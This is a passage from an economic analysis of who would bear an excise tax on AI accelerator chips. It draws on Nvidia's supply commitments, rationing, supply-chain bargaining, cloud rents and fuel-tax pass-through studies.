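Nvidia's supplier contracts give some idea of how far ahead it has to plan. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts its supply and capacity commitments at $279 billion in late July, up from $119 billion three months earlier. Most of the increase was for memory. Almost all of the $279 billion is due by the end of fiscal 2029, including $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that the commitments had reached $390 billion by November,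 more than 13 times Nvidia's direct costs in the October quarter.

These commitments also make Nvidia less likely to respond to a tax by cutting output. If the company in the example has already promised its suppliers $15 of the $25 that each chip costs, making one fewer chip saves it only $10, so the threshold rises from $50 to $65. Nvidia's threshold would rise for the same reason, unless it could cancel its orders or keep the parts for later.

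New capacity for packaging chips is coming, but slowly. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus makes substrates, the boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the system. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full expansion is due in the third quarter of 2028.

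Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reports that the packaging company SPIL will add capacity for Nvidia by mid-2029, with several billion dollars from Nvidia. Agreements worth nearly $3 billion with another packaging company, Amkor, include advance payments to help it expand in Arizona and South Korea. Plans from October would raise total substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level over three years and double testing capacity between 2026 and 2027.

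All of this comes from Nvidia, which benefits if investors believe it can sell everything it makes. But the company is spending heavily to get more parts, and a monopolist holding back output to keep prices high would have no reason to do so.

### When the seller charges less than it could

Now suppose the company with 50 chips charges $100 instead of $125. Buyers want 75 chips, so 25 orders go unfilled and the company has to decide which customers to supply. If the government introduces the $20 tax, the company can raise its price to $120. Buyers still want 55 chips at that price, so it sells all 50 and keeps $100 on each, as before. Buyers pay the whole tax, so the pass-through rate is 1.

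The company can raise its price by up to $25 this way. If the tax is $40, the company can raise the price to $125 and absorb the other $15.

| | Price before the tax | Price with a $20 tax | Seller's loss | Buyers' extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the market-clearing price | $125 | $125 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Seller charges less and rations | $100 | $120 | $0 | $1,000 |

But the company could have raised its price to $120 at any time, even without a tax, and made $1,000 more. So whether it would pass on the tax depends on why it was charging only $100.

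Customers order chips many months ahead, so a chipmaker may still be filling orders at prices it agreed to before the shortage got worse. The contracts for those orders would then determine who pays a new tax. A chipmaker might also hold prices down because it worries that customers would resent it for exploiting a shortage. A tax would give it an excuse to charge more, and it would probably pass on the full amount.

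Nvidia has another reason to limit price increases, because higher prices would encourage Google, Amazon and others to invest more in their own chips. It would therefore be more willing to pass a tax on to buyers if the tax also covered those chips.

Nvidia can also make money from its customers after it sells them chips. On the August call, Kress described agreements in which Nvidia guarantees some of a smaller cloud company's revenue and receives a share of any revenue above that level. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. If cheap chips help these companies grow, Nvidia gets back some of the money it gives up by charging less, and passing on a tax would reduce that income.

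### Does Nvidia ration its chips?

In August, Nvidia's customers forecast that they would buy about 18% more than Nvidia expected to supply. If those forecasts were accurate, closing the gap through price alone would require an increase of about 18% if the price elasticity of demand were 1, or about 8% if it were 2. Without losing a sale, Nvidia could therefore pass on all of a 10% excise at an elasticity of 1 and most of it at an elasticity of 2.

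But customers have good reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage. A cloud company that needs 1,000 chips and expects to get two thirds of its order may ask for 1,500. The real gap could therefore be much smaller than 18%.

Nvidia's description of how it allocates chips is better evidence. According to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, Nvidia said on its November call that it charges all customers on the same basis and allocates chips mainly by whether customers' data centers are ready and their funding is in place. A seller charging the market-clearing price wouldn't need such a rule, because the price alone would reduce orders to the number of chips available.

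Rental prices suggest the same thing. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that customers are renewing long leases on Nvidia's old Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Cailian Press adds that rents for the newer B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch. On the August call, Huang said he had heard that investments in computing power were paying for themselves in less than a year, though this is hearsay and he had an interest in selling the chips. If such returns were typical, cloud companies would be willing to pay much more for chips that last several years.

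The rise in rents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because cloud companies that bought B300s at launch may have paid a fair price for an uncertain investment and then been lucky. Who pays a tax depends on whether new orders are too cheap now. Kress said in August that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, yet she expected the shortage to last through all of that year, which suggests that even the higher prices won't clear the market.

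Nvidia has given large buyers longer to pay, and in August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations connected with a data-center site for OpenAI. This is harder to explain if Nvidia has more eager customers than chips, because it shouldn't then need to help them pay. Perhaps many customers want chips but can't yet raise the money or find enough electricity. Nvidia may also be securing sales for the years after the shortage ends.

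Nvidia probably sells its chips for less than the market-clearing price, though nobody outside the company can say how much less. A small excise could therefore fall on its customers, up to the size of that gap. Nvidia would have to absorb any tax beyond that, until the tax was high enough to make cutting output worthwhile.

### When only one country has the tax

So far we have assumed that the tax applies to every chip the company sells. If only one country taxes the chips, sellers can send more of them elsewhere, so buyers in that country bear more of the tax.

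Suppose the total supply of chips is fixed and sellers receive the same price everywhere after tax. Buyers in the taxing country pay that price plus the tax. If sellers did not lower their price, these buyers would want fewer chips and buyers elsewhere would not want more, so some chips would go unsold. Sellers therefore have to cut their price everywhere until buyers in other countries take the chips the taxing country gives up.

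Let s be the taxing country's share of world sales, and let eT and eU be the elasticities of demand in the taxed and untaxed markets. Let x be the fraction of the tax by which the sellers' price falls. Buyers in the taxing country then pay the remaining fraction, 1 − x. For a small tax, the chips they give up are proportional to s × eT × (1 − x), and the extra chips that other countries buy are proportional to (1 − s) × eU × x. Setting these equal gives the sellers' share:

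x = s·eT ÷ [s·eT + (1 − s)·eU]

If the taxing country buys 70% of the world's chips and the two elasticities are equal, x is 0.7. Suppose both elasticities are 1, the price is $30,000 and the tax is $3,000. Sellers' after-tax price falls by $2,100 to $27,900. Buyers in the taxing country pay $30,900, 3% more than before, and buyers elsewhere pay 7% less. About two of every 100 chips move from the taxing country to other countries.

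Sellers lose more than x suggests, because the price they receive also falls on chips sold abroad. They lose $2,100 on each of 100 chips, or $210,000. The government collects about the same amount, from 70 chips at $3,000 each. Buyers in the taxing country lose about $63,000, and foreign buyers gain about that much. In effect, the country has taxed the chip companies and made its own AI developers pay a little more while their foreign competitors pay less.

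The split changes with the size of the country and with the two elasticities.

| Share of world sales (s) | Elasticity in taxed market (eT) | Elasticity in untaxed markets (eU) | Sellers' share of the tax | Taxed buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 95% |

A country that buys 5% of the world's chips can't do much to lower their price, so its own buyers would pay nearly all of the tax. The United States could lower the price much more. Its five largest cloud companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, but that figure is only a rough guide to s because the companies keep some of their chips in other countries.

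Companies might also move their data centers abroad to avoid the tax. This reduces tax revenue but doesn't directly change the split. When a company installs a chip in Canada instead of Texas, demand falls in the US and rises by the same amount in Canada, so sellers don't have to lower their price to sell it. The elasticities in the formula should therefore count only the purchases that companies add or give up altogether, not those they move.

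The formula's weakest assumption is that sellers receive the same after-tax price in every country. This would hold if sellers could send each chip to whichever country paid more, but export controls prevent this for some countries. On the August call, Kress said Nvidia's forecasts included no revenue from data-center chips in China. If the remaining foreign buyers couldn't easily use more chips, perhaps because they lacked electricity, eU would be low and sellers would bear more of the tax.

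Nvidia could also set a different price in each country. If it were the only seller and demand were linear in both markets, it would move half as many chips abroad, because sending more would lower its foreign prices too far. In the 70% example, buyers in the taxing country would bear 15% of the tax instead of 30%.

Rationing changes the result much more. If Nvidia charges every country the same pre-tax price and has unfilled orders everywhere, it can add one country's tax to bills there without lowering that price and still sell every chip. Buyers in the taxing country would pay the whole tax until the unfilled orders ran out, whatever the country's share of world sales.

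### What changes as new factories open

A shortage protects buyers from a tax only while output can't grow. Over several years, the tax also affects how much new capacity companies build, and therefore the price of chips.

Suppose the company with 50 chips can build new factories at a cost of $20 for each chip they will make. Without a tax, it expands until it can make 65 chips, and the price falls from $125 to $110. With a permanent $20 tax, each extra chip is less profitable, so the company stops at 55 and the price falls only to $120. If many companies could build factories and compete freely, they would keep expanding until the price just covered their costs.

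| | Price without a tax | Price with a $20 tax | Paid by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 50 chips | $125 | $125 | $0 |
| One seller, after expansion | $110 | $120 | $10 |
| Many competing sellers, after expansion | $45 | $65 | $20 |

Buyers might never notice they were paying the tax, because the price doesn't rise when the tax begins and still falls when the new factories open. They pay because the price would have fallen further without the tax. An economist who compared prices just before and after the tax began would conclude that sellers bore all of it.

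Nvidia's supply plans suggest how long the first row of the table might apply. A tax that began in early 2027 would come too late to change that year's output much. It could start to affect output in 2028 and 2029, when the expansions at Kinsus and SPIL are due, but Nvidia has already committed to those, so the tax would mainly affect projects that companies haven't yet agreed to.

Demand could also grow as fast as capacity, and the shortage would then last for many years. Sellers would seem to bear the tax each year, because that year's output would be almost fixed. But the tax would have led companies to build less capacity in earlier years, so output would be lower than it would have been without the tax.

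A temporary tax avoids much of this problem. If the company in the example knows the tax will end before its new factories open, it still expands output to 65 chips. But it has to believe the government will end the tax, and governments often extend temporary taxes that raise a lot of money.

### Is scarcity rent a good thing to tax?

Many economists like taxes on scarcity rent because they raise money without changing what anyone produces. The usual example is land, because taxing its value doesn't reduce the amount of it. In the 50-chip example, a $20 tax costs the seller exactly what the government collects, and buyers lose nothing. With spare capacity, buyers and the seller together lost more than the government collected.

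The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that taxes on computing power are about as bad as taxes can be. One of his main arguments comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions governments should tax final goods rather than the inputs businesses use to make them. Computing power is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and many other things, so a tax on it would raise costs in all of them.

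Albrecht also opposes taxes on capital, which includes chips and data centers. Investors who can easily put their money elsewhere will build less when a government taxes what they build. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. In his view, the tax therefore falls on many of the people it is supposed to help.

Both arguments depend on the tax raising the price of computing power or reducing the amount of it. During a shortage, a moderate excise might do neither. If Nvidia charged the market-clearing price and absorbed the tax, drug companies and weather forecasters would pay the same price as without it. Albrecht says his argument about wages applies when the supply of capital is elastic, but the supply of accelerators is not elastic in the short run.

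This is also a problem for some supporters of the tax. Albrecht quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who considers a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Albrecht agrees that it would, though he thinks that is a bad goal. But if companies sell the same number of chips at the same prices with the tax as without it, the tax doesn't slow automation or restrain the growth of AI.

Albrecht's case is much stronger over a longer period. Unlike land, chip factories have to be built, and companies build more of them partly because of the high profits they earn in a shortage. A permanent tax would reduce those profits. Nvidia would still have enough cash to invest, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone, but even a company with plenty of cash won't pay for a factory that it expects to be unprofitable after tax.

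If chips are rationed, buyers would pay more for them under the tax, as Albrecht fears, so the tax could raise costs for the businesses that use them. But buyers would get just as many chips in total, and some of those chips might go to better uses. At $100, a customer who values a chip at $105 can get one while another who values it at $170 goes without. At $120, the first customer would drop out, and the chip could go to the second.

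Albrecht has other objections that don't depend on the shortage. A law would have to define which chips to tax, and companies would look for ways around any definition. He also cites the economist Anton Korinek, who expects a compute tax to raise little money. A 10% excise on all of Nvidia's data-center sales worldwide would raise about $39 billion a year at the October quarter's rate, if Nvidia absorbed it. That is well under 1% of US federal spending, and a US-only tax would raise less. It could pay for a substantial government program, but not for the universal basic income Albrecht has in mind when he says a tax wouldn't raise enough.

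## How is the tax divided along the supply chain?

The examples so far assumed that the chip company had fixed costs and that buyers used the chips themselves. In practice, Nvidia negotiates prices with suppliers that make large profits, and many of its customers rent the chips out. An excise could change any of these prices, so a company that doesn't pay the tax to the government could still lose money because of it.

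### Markups on top of markups

In the earlier example with spare capacity and linear demand, a company made chips for $25 each and sold 750 of them at $100 each. Now suppose it sells to a cloud company that has no rivals and no other costs, and that rents out each chip for its whole life for a single payment. The renters have the same demand as the earlier buyers. The chip company still does best by charging $100, but the cloud company adds its own markup and charges $137.50, so it rents out only 375 chips.

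If the two companies merged, they would charge $100, rent out 750 chips and make $56,250. When they set prices separately, they make only about $42,200 between them, because each ignores how its own markup reduces the other's profit. Economists call this problem double marginalization.

A $20 specific tax on the chip sale raises the chip price by $10, and the cloud company passes on only half of that.

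| | Chip company | Cloud company | Renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price charged without the tax | $100 | $137.50 | |
| Price charged with the tax | $110 | $142.50 | |
| Total loss from the tax | $7,000 | $3,500 | $1,750 |

Renters pay only $5 of the $20 because pass-through rates multiply along the supply chain, and each of the two stages passes on half. If the rates were above one, the increase would grow at each stage. For example, if demand had a constant elasticity of 4/3, each dollar of tax would raise the chip price by $4 and the rental price by $16.

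Nvidia's supply chain has large markups at more than one stage. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, puts the foundry's gross margin at 66.4%, so TSMC's direct costs are about $34 for every $100 it charges. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times its direct costs, or $400 for every $100 it pays suppliers.

But companies this large usually negotiate quantity as well as price. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. When a contract covers both, the two sides can choose the quantity that maximizes their combined profit. The price then only determines how they divide that profit, which a tax reduces.

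### Would TSMC and the memory makers accept less?

Suppose an accelerator sells for $100 during a shortage, and a tax would not change its price or the number sold. Its memory costs the memory maker $10 to produce, and the chip company spends $10 on everything else, which leaves $80 of profit. If the two companies can deal only with each other and they split the profit evenly, the chip company pays $50 for the memory.

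A $20 tax on the accelerator reduces the shared profit to $60. With an even split, the memory price falls to $40, so the memory maker bears half of the tax even though its own product isn't taxed. If it had enough bargaining power to get 70% of the profit, it would also bear 70% of the tax.

This changes if another customer wants the memory and doesn't have to pay the tax.

| Best offer from another customer | Memory price without the tax | Memory price with the tax | Memory maker's loss | Chip company's loss |
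|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | $50 | $45 | $5 | $15 |
| $60 | $60 | $60 | $0 | $20 |

In a shortage, suppliers are probably closer to the bottom row. An excise on every accelerator would lower what AMD or Google could offer for memory, but not what makers of phones and ordinary servers could offer. A packaging plant that works only on accelerators has no such alternative customers, so its owner would find it harder to refuse a price cut.

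TSMC could afford to absorb part of the tax. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports record earnings, and the company expects an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5% in the last quarter of the year. Yet it plans basic price increases of 5% to 10% for 2027 to cover the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories, according to CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the decision "not opportunistic". Whatever the motive, a foundry that can raise prices with margins this high is under little pressure to share its customers' tax bills.

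Nvidia's alternatives may also be getting more expensive. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether Intel and other chip companies will now be freer to adjust their own prices.

Timing would also protect TSMC at first. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC had finished negotiating 2027 prices with customers by July. An excise that began in early 2027 would therefore take effect after they had settled the year's prices.

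Nvidia's memory contracts last longer. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to a copy of its financial commentary from Boardroom Alpha, and $390 billion a year later. Eastmoney attributes most of the latest increase to memory purchases spread over several years. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Colette Kress said the supply agreements run through the end of the decade.

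If those contracts fix the price of memory, its makers would bear none of a new excise until the contracts expire. If they let prices follow the market, the makers still wouldn't need to offer Nvidia a discount while memory is scarce. They would be more likely to bear part of the tax in a glut, when Nvidia could threaten to buy elsewhere.

Nvidia's suppliers couldn't cover much of an ad valorem tax even if they offered large discounts, because Nvidia's purchases are small compared with its sales. In the October quarter, a 10% excise on its data-center sales would have come to about $9.8 billion. Its direct costs were about $29 billion, so a 10% discount on all of those costs would have covered less than a third of the tax.

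### Who pays first?

Suppose a cloud company has ordered 1,000 accelerators at $35,000 each when the government introduces a 10% excise. If the contract lets the seller add new taxes to the bill, the cloud company pays another $3.5 million. If the contract fixes the total price, the seller owes about $3.2 million in tax out of the $35 million it receives.

Many sales contracts quote prices before tax and make the buyer pay any sales tax. An excise on the manufacturer might not count as a sales tax, so who pays it could depend on the contract's wording. The law could also settle this question by exempting chips ordered before a certain date. If the cloud company imports the racks itself, it might have to send the tax to the government.

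Nvidia's response to rising component costs suggests that many of its prices are hard to change once agreed. Park (2026) explains in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, that Nvidia can't easily raise prices on existing orders and plans to include the extra cost in new ones. If its contracts treat taxes the same way, Nvidia would pay an excise on old orders and its customers could pay it on new ones. The shift to customers could take a long time with orders as large as the one from AWS.

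A hyperscaler that threatens to buy fewer chips doesn't have much leverage over Nvidia while other customers are also waiting for them. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-center business earned in the October quarter, and some have chips of their own, which could help them negotiate a better deal than other customers. But sales to those other data-center customers nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

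Nvidia's policy of charging every customer the same price also makes a discount for any one of them costly. Nvidia can instead give customers more time to pay, and the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found that its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra 15 days is worth 0.2% of the price. Some large customers probably got much more time than the average, but the benefit would still be small next to a 10% tax.

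### Why cloud rents might not rise

Suppose Nvidia does pass the tax on, and cloud companies pay 10% more for their chips. They would like to recover this from the AI developers who rent the chips. But hourly rents depend on the supply of computing power and the demand for it, not directly on what the owner paid for the chip.

Once a cloud company has installed a chip, it earns more by renting it out than by leaving it idle, as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. If $9.52 an hour is the highest price at which customers will rent all the available B200s, an owner who asks for $10 to recover the tax will lose customers to other owners. The tax raises rents only if it leads companies to install fewer chips.

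Rents in 2026 have not followed what owners paid for their chips. Some Hopper rents have doubled, although the owners bought those chips years ago. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents for two similar chips moving in opposite directions in the last week of November, to $9.52 and $10.85 an hour.

These figures are implied prices, and actual deals may be cheaper. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, about 29% more than an index based on transactions. Large customers with multi-year contracts may pay even less.

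Based on Nvidia's own figures, cloud companies probably wouldn't install fewer chips if the tax made them more expensive, at least for now. On the August call, Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $60 billion, including $40 billion of Nvidia equipment. In November, Kress used annual revenue of nearly $50 billion as an example for a data center of that size. A 10% excise on the equipment would add $4 billion to the cost, or about one month of the revenue in Kress's example.

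Nvidia benefits when data centers look profitable, and the revenue figure doesn't subtract the cost of electricity, staff and interest. But even if the true revenue were a third lower, the tax would equal only about six weeks of it. Cloud companies would probably still want every chip they could get. In that case rents would stay the same, and cloud companies would lose the $4 billion.

AI developers could therefore escape the tax even if Nvidia passed all of it on. But a developer might have a contract that links its rent to the cost of the hardware. It might also be paying less than the market rate, in which case the cloud company could ask for more, though it could do that at the next renewal even without a tax. And a developer that buys its own chips has no cloud company to absorb the tax. Google is already in this position, and Cailian Press reports that the frontier labs have started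 building their own data centers.

Cloud companies would shield their customers from the tax only while chips are scarce. When chips are plentiful, rents have to cover the full cost of a new chip, including any tax. In the earlier example, a 10% excise on an expensive rack came to $4,900 per GPU. Spread over four years, with the GPU rented out 80% of the time, this is about 17 cents per rented hour before interest.

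If the US alone imposed the tax, American cloud companies would find it hard to recover even that much. Developers can send much of their work to data centers in other countries, so chip rents in Texas can't stay far above those in Canada.

### Could AI developers charge their customers more?

If rents did rise, an AI developer's response would depend on what it uses the chips for. Each extra token served to customers takes computing power, so higher rents raise the marginal cost of tokens. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, so once the model exists, its most profitable price doesn't depend on what the training cost.

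Companies that host the same open-source model have little choice but to pass on higher serving costs. The OpenRouter data suggested that each would lose many customers if it alone raised its price, but a rise in chip rents affects all of them at once. In a competitive market where every host can rent more chips at the going rate, the pass-through rate is close to 1. But a host with untaxed chips in another country could undercut them.

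OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to set prices because nobody else can sell their models. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, according to Cailian Press. How much of the tax they pass on depends on the curvature of demand, as it does for Nvidia. Open-source models limit how much OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, but the hosts of those models would also pay more to rent chips.

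One clue to whether the labs would absorb the tax is that they seem to have more demand than they can serve. Kress said on a call in August that computing power, not technology or customer demand, was limiting their growth. Huang described the labs' margins as "fantastic" on the same call, but Nvidia has invested heavily in the labs, and high margins wouldn't tell us whether they would absorb the tax.

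A developer that is short of computing power is in the same position as Nvidia, whose supply of chips is limited. It can pass on higher rents only if it has been charging less than customers would pay. In that case, it could raise its prices or give subscribers less for the same monthly fee.

Token prices have fallen by nearly 60% since May even though rents have gone up. This is possible because newer chips and better software produce more tokens per hour. Nvidia says its latest system, Vera Rubin, produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the previous generation's cost. With token costs falling so fast, customers would probably experience a chip tax as a slightly slower fall in prices.

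The developer's investors would bear higher training costs first. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, quotes Kress as saying that AI companies raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026 and spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing power. That is about $280 billion in six months. If computing power became more expensive, developers could afford less training unless investors put in more money. Fewer or smaller training runs could eventually leave customers with worse models, a loss that wouldn't appear in any price.

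### What comes back to Nvidia

Nvidia owns shares in some of its customers, so it would bear a small part of their losses. It has invested nearly $50 billion in the frontier labs. Tunguz puts the total at $101 billion by including shares in other startups and in the smaller cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's stakes in the labs are probably too small to stop it from passing on a tax. The labs will account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue this year. If customers bore the whole tax in proportion to their purchases, and Nvidia owned a tenth of every lab, Nvidia would bear 1.5 cents of each dollar of tax it passed on, as a shareholder. Even if the labs bore the entire tax, Nvidia's share would be 10 cents.

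Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with smaller cloud companies work differently. Nvidia guarantees a minimum rent, which reassures the banks that lend to the project (Fortune, 2026). Kress said that Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from its share of the rent above that minimum.

Suppose such a company earns $100 million a year in rent, and Nvidia takes 20% of everything above $40 million, or $12 million. If a tax adds $10 million a year to the company's hardware costs and rents don't change, Nvidia still gets $12 million, because the deal shares revenue, not profit. If rents rise by $10 million to cover the tax, Nvidia's share rises to $14 million. An existing deal therefore shifts none of the tax burden back to Nvidia unless the company's revenue falls.

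In new deals, however, a cloud company that expects to pay more for its chips has less profit to share, so it would probably ask Nvidia to accept a smaller percentage or guarantee more of the capacity. This is like the earlier bargaining example, with Nvidia in the supplier's role.

Nvidia would also lose if a tax pushed a financially weak customer into default. Its guarantees total $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Those obligations take effect only as each building is ready, starting in fiscal 2029, and they shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia could also rent the space or the chips to someone else, so it is unlikely to lose the full amount. But the risk is greatest when demand for AI is weak, which is also when customers would find a tax hardest to pay.

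Nvidia also rents computing power from cloud companies for its own research. In the autumn of 2025, it had $26 billion of multi-year cloud agreements. If a tax raised rental prices, Nvidia would eventually pay more as a customer.

### Which shareholders and countries would pay?

When a company absorbs a tax, the loss falls on whoever would have received the profit. If Nvidia absorbed $100 of excise, its taxable profit would normally fall by $100. It expects to pay 16% to 18% of its profit in income tax this year, so governments would lose roughly $17 and shareholders $83. Most of the $17 would probably come from the US Treasury, so a US excise would raise less than it appeared to.

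The loss would fall on the people who own Nvidia's shares when investors realize the tax is coming. The share price would drop to reflect the lower profits, so later buyers would pay less. Employees paid partly in shares would also lose.

How the tax is split between Nvidia and its largest customers makes little difference to many savers. An American whose retirement fund tracks the stock market owns a stake in Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The fund loses about the same amount whether Nvidia absorbs a dollar of tax or passes it on to Microsoft. The split matters much more to someone who has invested in only one of these companies.

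| Where the burden falls | Who loses | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Shareholders and employees, through a lower share price | United States, with some foreign investors |
| TSMC | Shareholders, including Taiwan's government | Taiwan, the United States and other countries |
| Memory makers | Shareholders, including South Korea's public pension fund | South Korea, and the United States through Micron |
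| Hyperscalers | Shareholders | United States, with some foreign investors |
| Smaller cloud companies | Shareholders, and lenders if a company fails | The United States and many other countries |
| AI developers | Venture investors, employees and corporate backers such as Nvidia | Mostly the United States |
| Users of AI | Businesses and subscribers | Worldwide |

A government that wanted foreigners to pay the tax would prefer the burden to fall on suppliers. If SK Hynix accepted a lower price for its memory, for example, it would in effect bear part of the US excise. But memory makers have little reason to cut prices during a shortage. Foreign investors, including Americans, also own large parts of TSMC and the Korean companies, so some of the loss would fall on American savers.

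Foreign users could also pay part of a US excise. American AI developers sell tokens all over the world, so if they raised their prices, a business in Germany would help pay the tax. Cloud companies in countries such as Japan and Australia, however, buy Nvidia's chips for data centers at home. A US tax that exempted exports wouldn't apply to those chips, and the companies might even pay less for them.

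## What have excises on goods with few sellers done to prices?

No government has put a general excise on accelerators, so the best evidence on pass-through comes from taxes on other goods. Economists usually compare how prices changed where a tax rose with how they changed where it didn't. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. If the method is sound, the true pass-through rate is usually within two standard errors of the estimate.

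Most of this research covers US state and city taxes, and most of it uses retail prices rather than manufacturers' prices. That makes the findings harder to apply to Nvidia, which sells worldwide and doesn't sell to its largest customers through retailers.

### Fuel taxes when refineries are full

An oil refinery running close to its limit can't make much more fuel, whatever the price. It is the closest match to a sold-out chip supply chain among the cases where economists have studied how taxes affect prices. *Fuel Tax Incidence and Supply Conditions* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2011) examined how US state fuel taxes affected prices at the pump and whether tight supply changed that effect.

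An early draft, *Tax Evasion and Commodity Tax Incidence* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008), gives the diesel results in detail. It compares monthly changes in each state's pump price with changes in its tax, using data from 22 states between the early 1980s and 2003, after removing price changes common to all the states that month, such as those caused by the cost of crude oil. A tax increase of 1 cent a gallon raised the price by 1.08 cents (standard error 0.07), and almost all of the increase came in the same month.

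For the years since 1990, the draft also splits the months by how much of the country's refinery capacity was in use.

| Refinery capacity in use | Pass-through rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 85% | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| 85% to 90% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 90% to 95% | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| Above 95% | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Sellers therefore seem to have paid about two fifths of a new diesel tax when refineries were running near capacity, and little or none of it otherwise. This fits the theory that sellers bear more of a tax when they can't change their output, although buyers paid more than half even then.

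The last estimate is very imprecise, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to slightly more than 1. States raised their diesel taxes in only 1.2% of the months in that row, or about seven times in the whole sample.

Season could also explain the lower pass-through, because nearly all of the months above 95% fell between April and September, and none fell between January and March. Picker (2011), summarizing the research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, repeats Marion and Muehlegger's warning that buyers may respond differently to prices at different times of year. If truckers are more sensitive to price in summer, pass-through would fall in those months even if refineries had spare capacity.

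Gasoline doesn't show the same pattern, though it comes from the same refineries. Marion and Muehlegger (2010) found that buyers paid the full gasoline tax in every season and at every level of refinery use. Picker reports that pass-through was higher when gasoline stocks were low, the opposite of what a simple shortage model predicts.

Results for gasoline were clearer for another supply constraint, state rules on fuel blends. Some states require different blends in different areas, so a supplier can't easily move fuel between them. Pass-through was 22 percentage points lower in states with two blends than in states with one. Blend rules are a cleaner test than refinery use because they don't depend on how much people want to drive that month. The 2011 version of the research concludes that pass-through falls when something constrains supply for reasons plausibly unrelated to demand.

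Demand for heating oil, by contrast, raises the pass-through of diesel taxes. Heating oil is chemically equivalent to diesel, but states don't charge highway tax on it, so a supplier can sell the same fuel for heating if truckers won't pay enough. In a month as cold as February in Chicago, pass-through was about 11 percentage points higher in a state where the share of households heating with oil was 20 percentage points higher. Buyers pay more of a tax when sellers can sell the product untaxed elsewhere, as chip companies could if only one country had an excise.

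The diesel result is a little surprising for the same reason. A single state buys only a small part of the country's fuel, so if suppliers could move diesel freely, buyers in that state would pay nearly all of its tax even when every refinery was running at capacity. The drop to 0.58 suggests that suppliers couldn't redirect fuel quickly enough. Accelerators are much easier to redirect, since shipping one costs very little compared with its price. The pass-through rate for a small country's chip tax should therefore be closer to 1 than the diesel rate was, and a tax on most of the world's chips might have a lower rate than the small country's.

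Germany's three-month cut in fuel tax in 2022 was closer to a national test. If output can't grow, a tax cut doesn't lower the price, and sellers keep the money. Weighting each sale by its size, Gregor and Haucap (2025), in *The Rise of Refinery Margins*, estimated that buyers received about 70% of the cut on gasoline and 58% on diesel. They suggest that refinery margins rose significantly when demand was higher. The diesel figure matches the American one, probably by coincidence, since the German estimate comes from a tax cut during an energy crisis.

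All of these taxes apply to every refinery that sells in the area. A tax on only one refinery would affect prices differently. Muehlegger and Sweeney separated refiners' costs into several components and found pass-through rates ranging from near zero to full. They explain this range largely by whether rivals share the cost, because a refiner can't easily raise its price to cover an expense that its competitors don't have. If an excise covered only Nvidia's chips, or only chips sold to outside customers, the rates near 1 in the diesel table would be a poor guide to its pass-through.

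### Buyers who shop around

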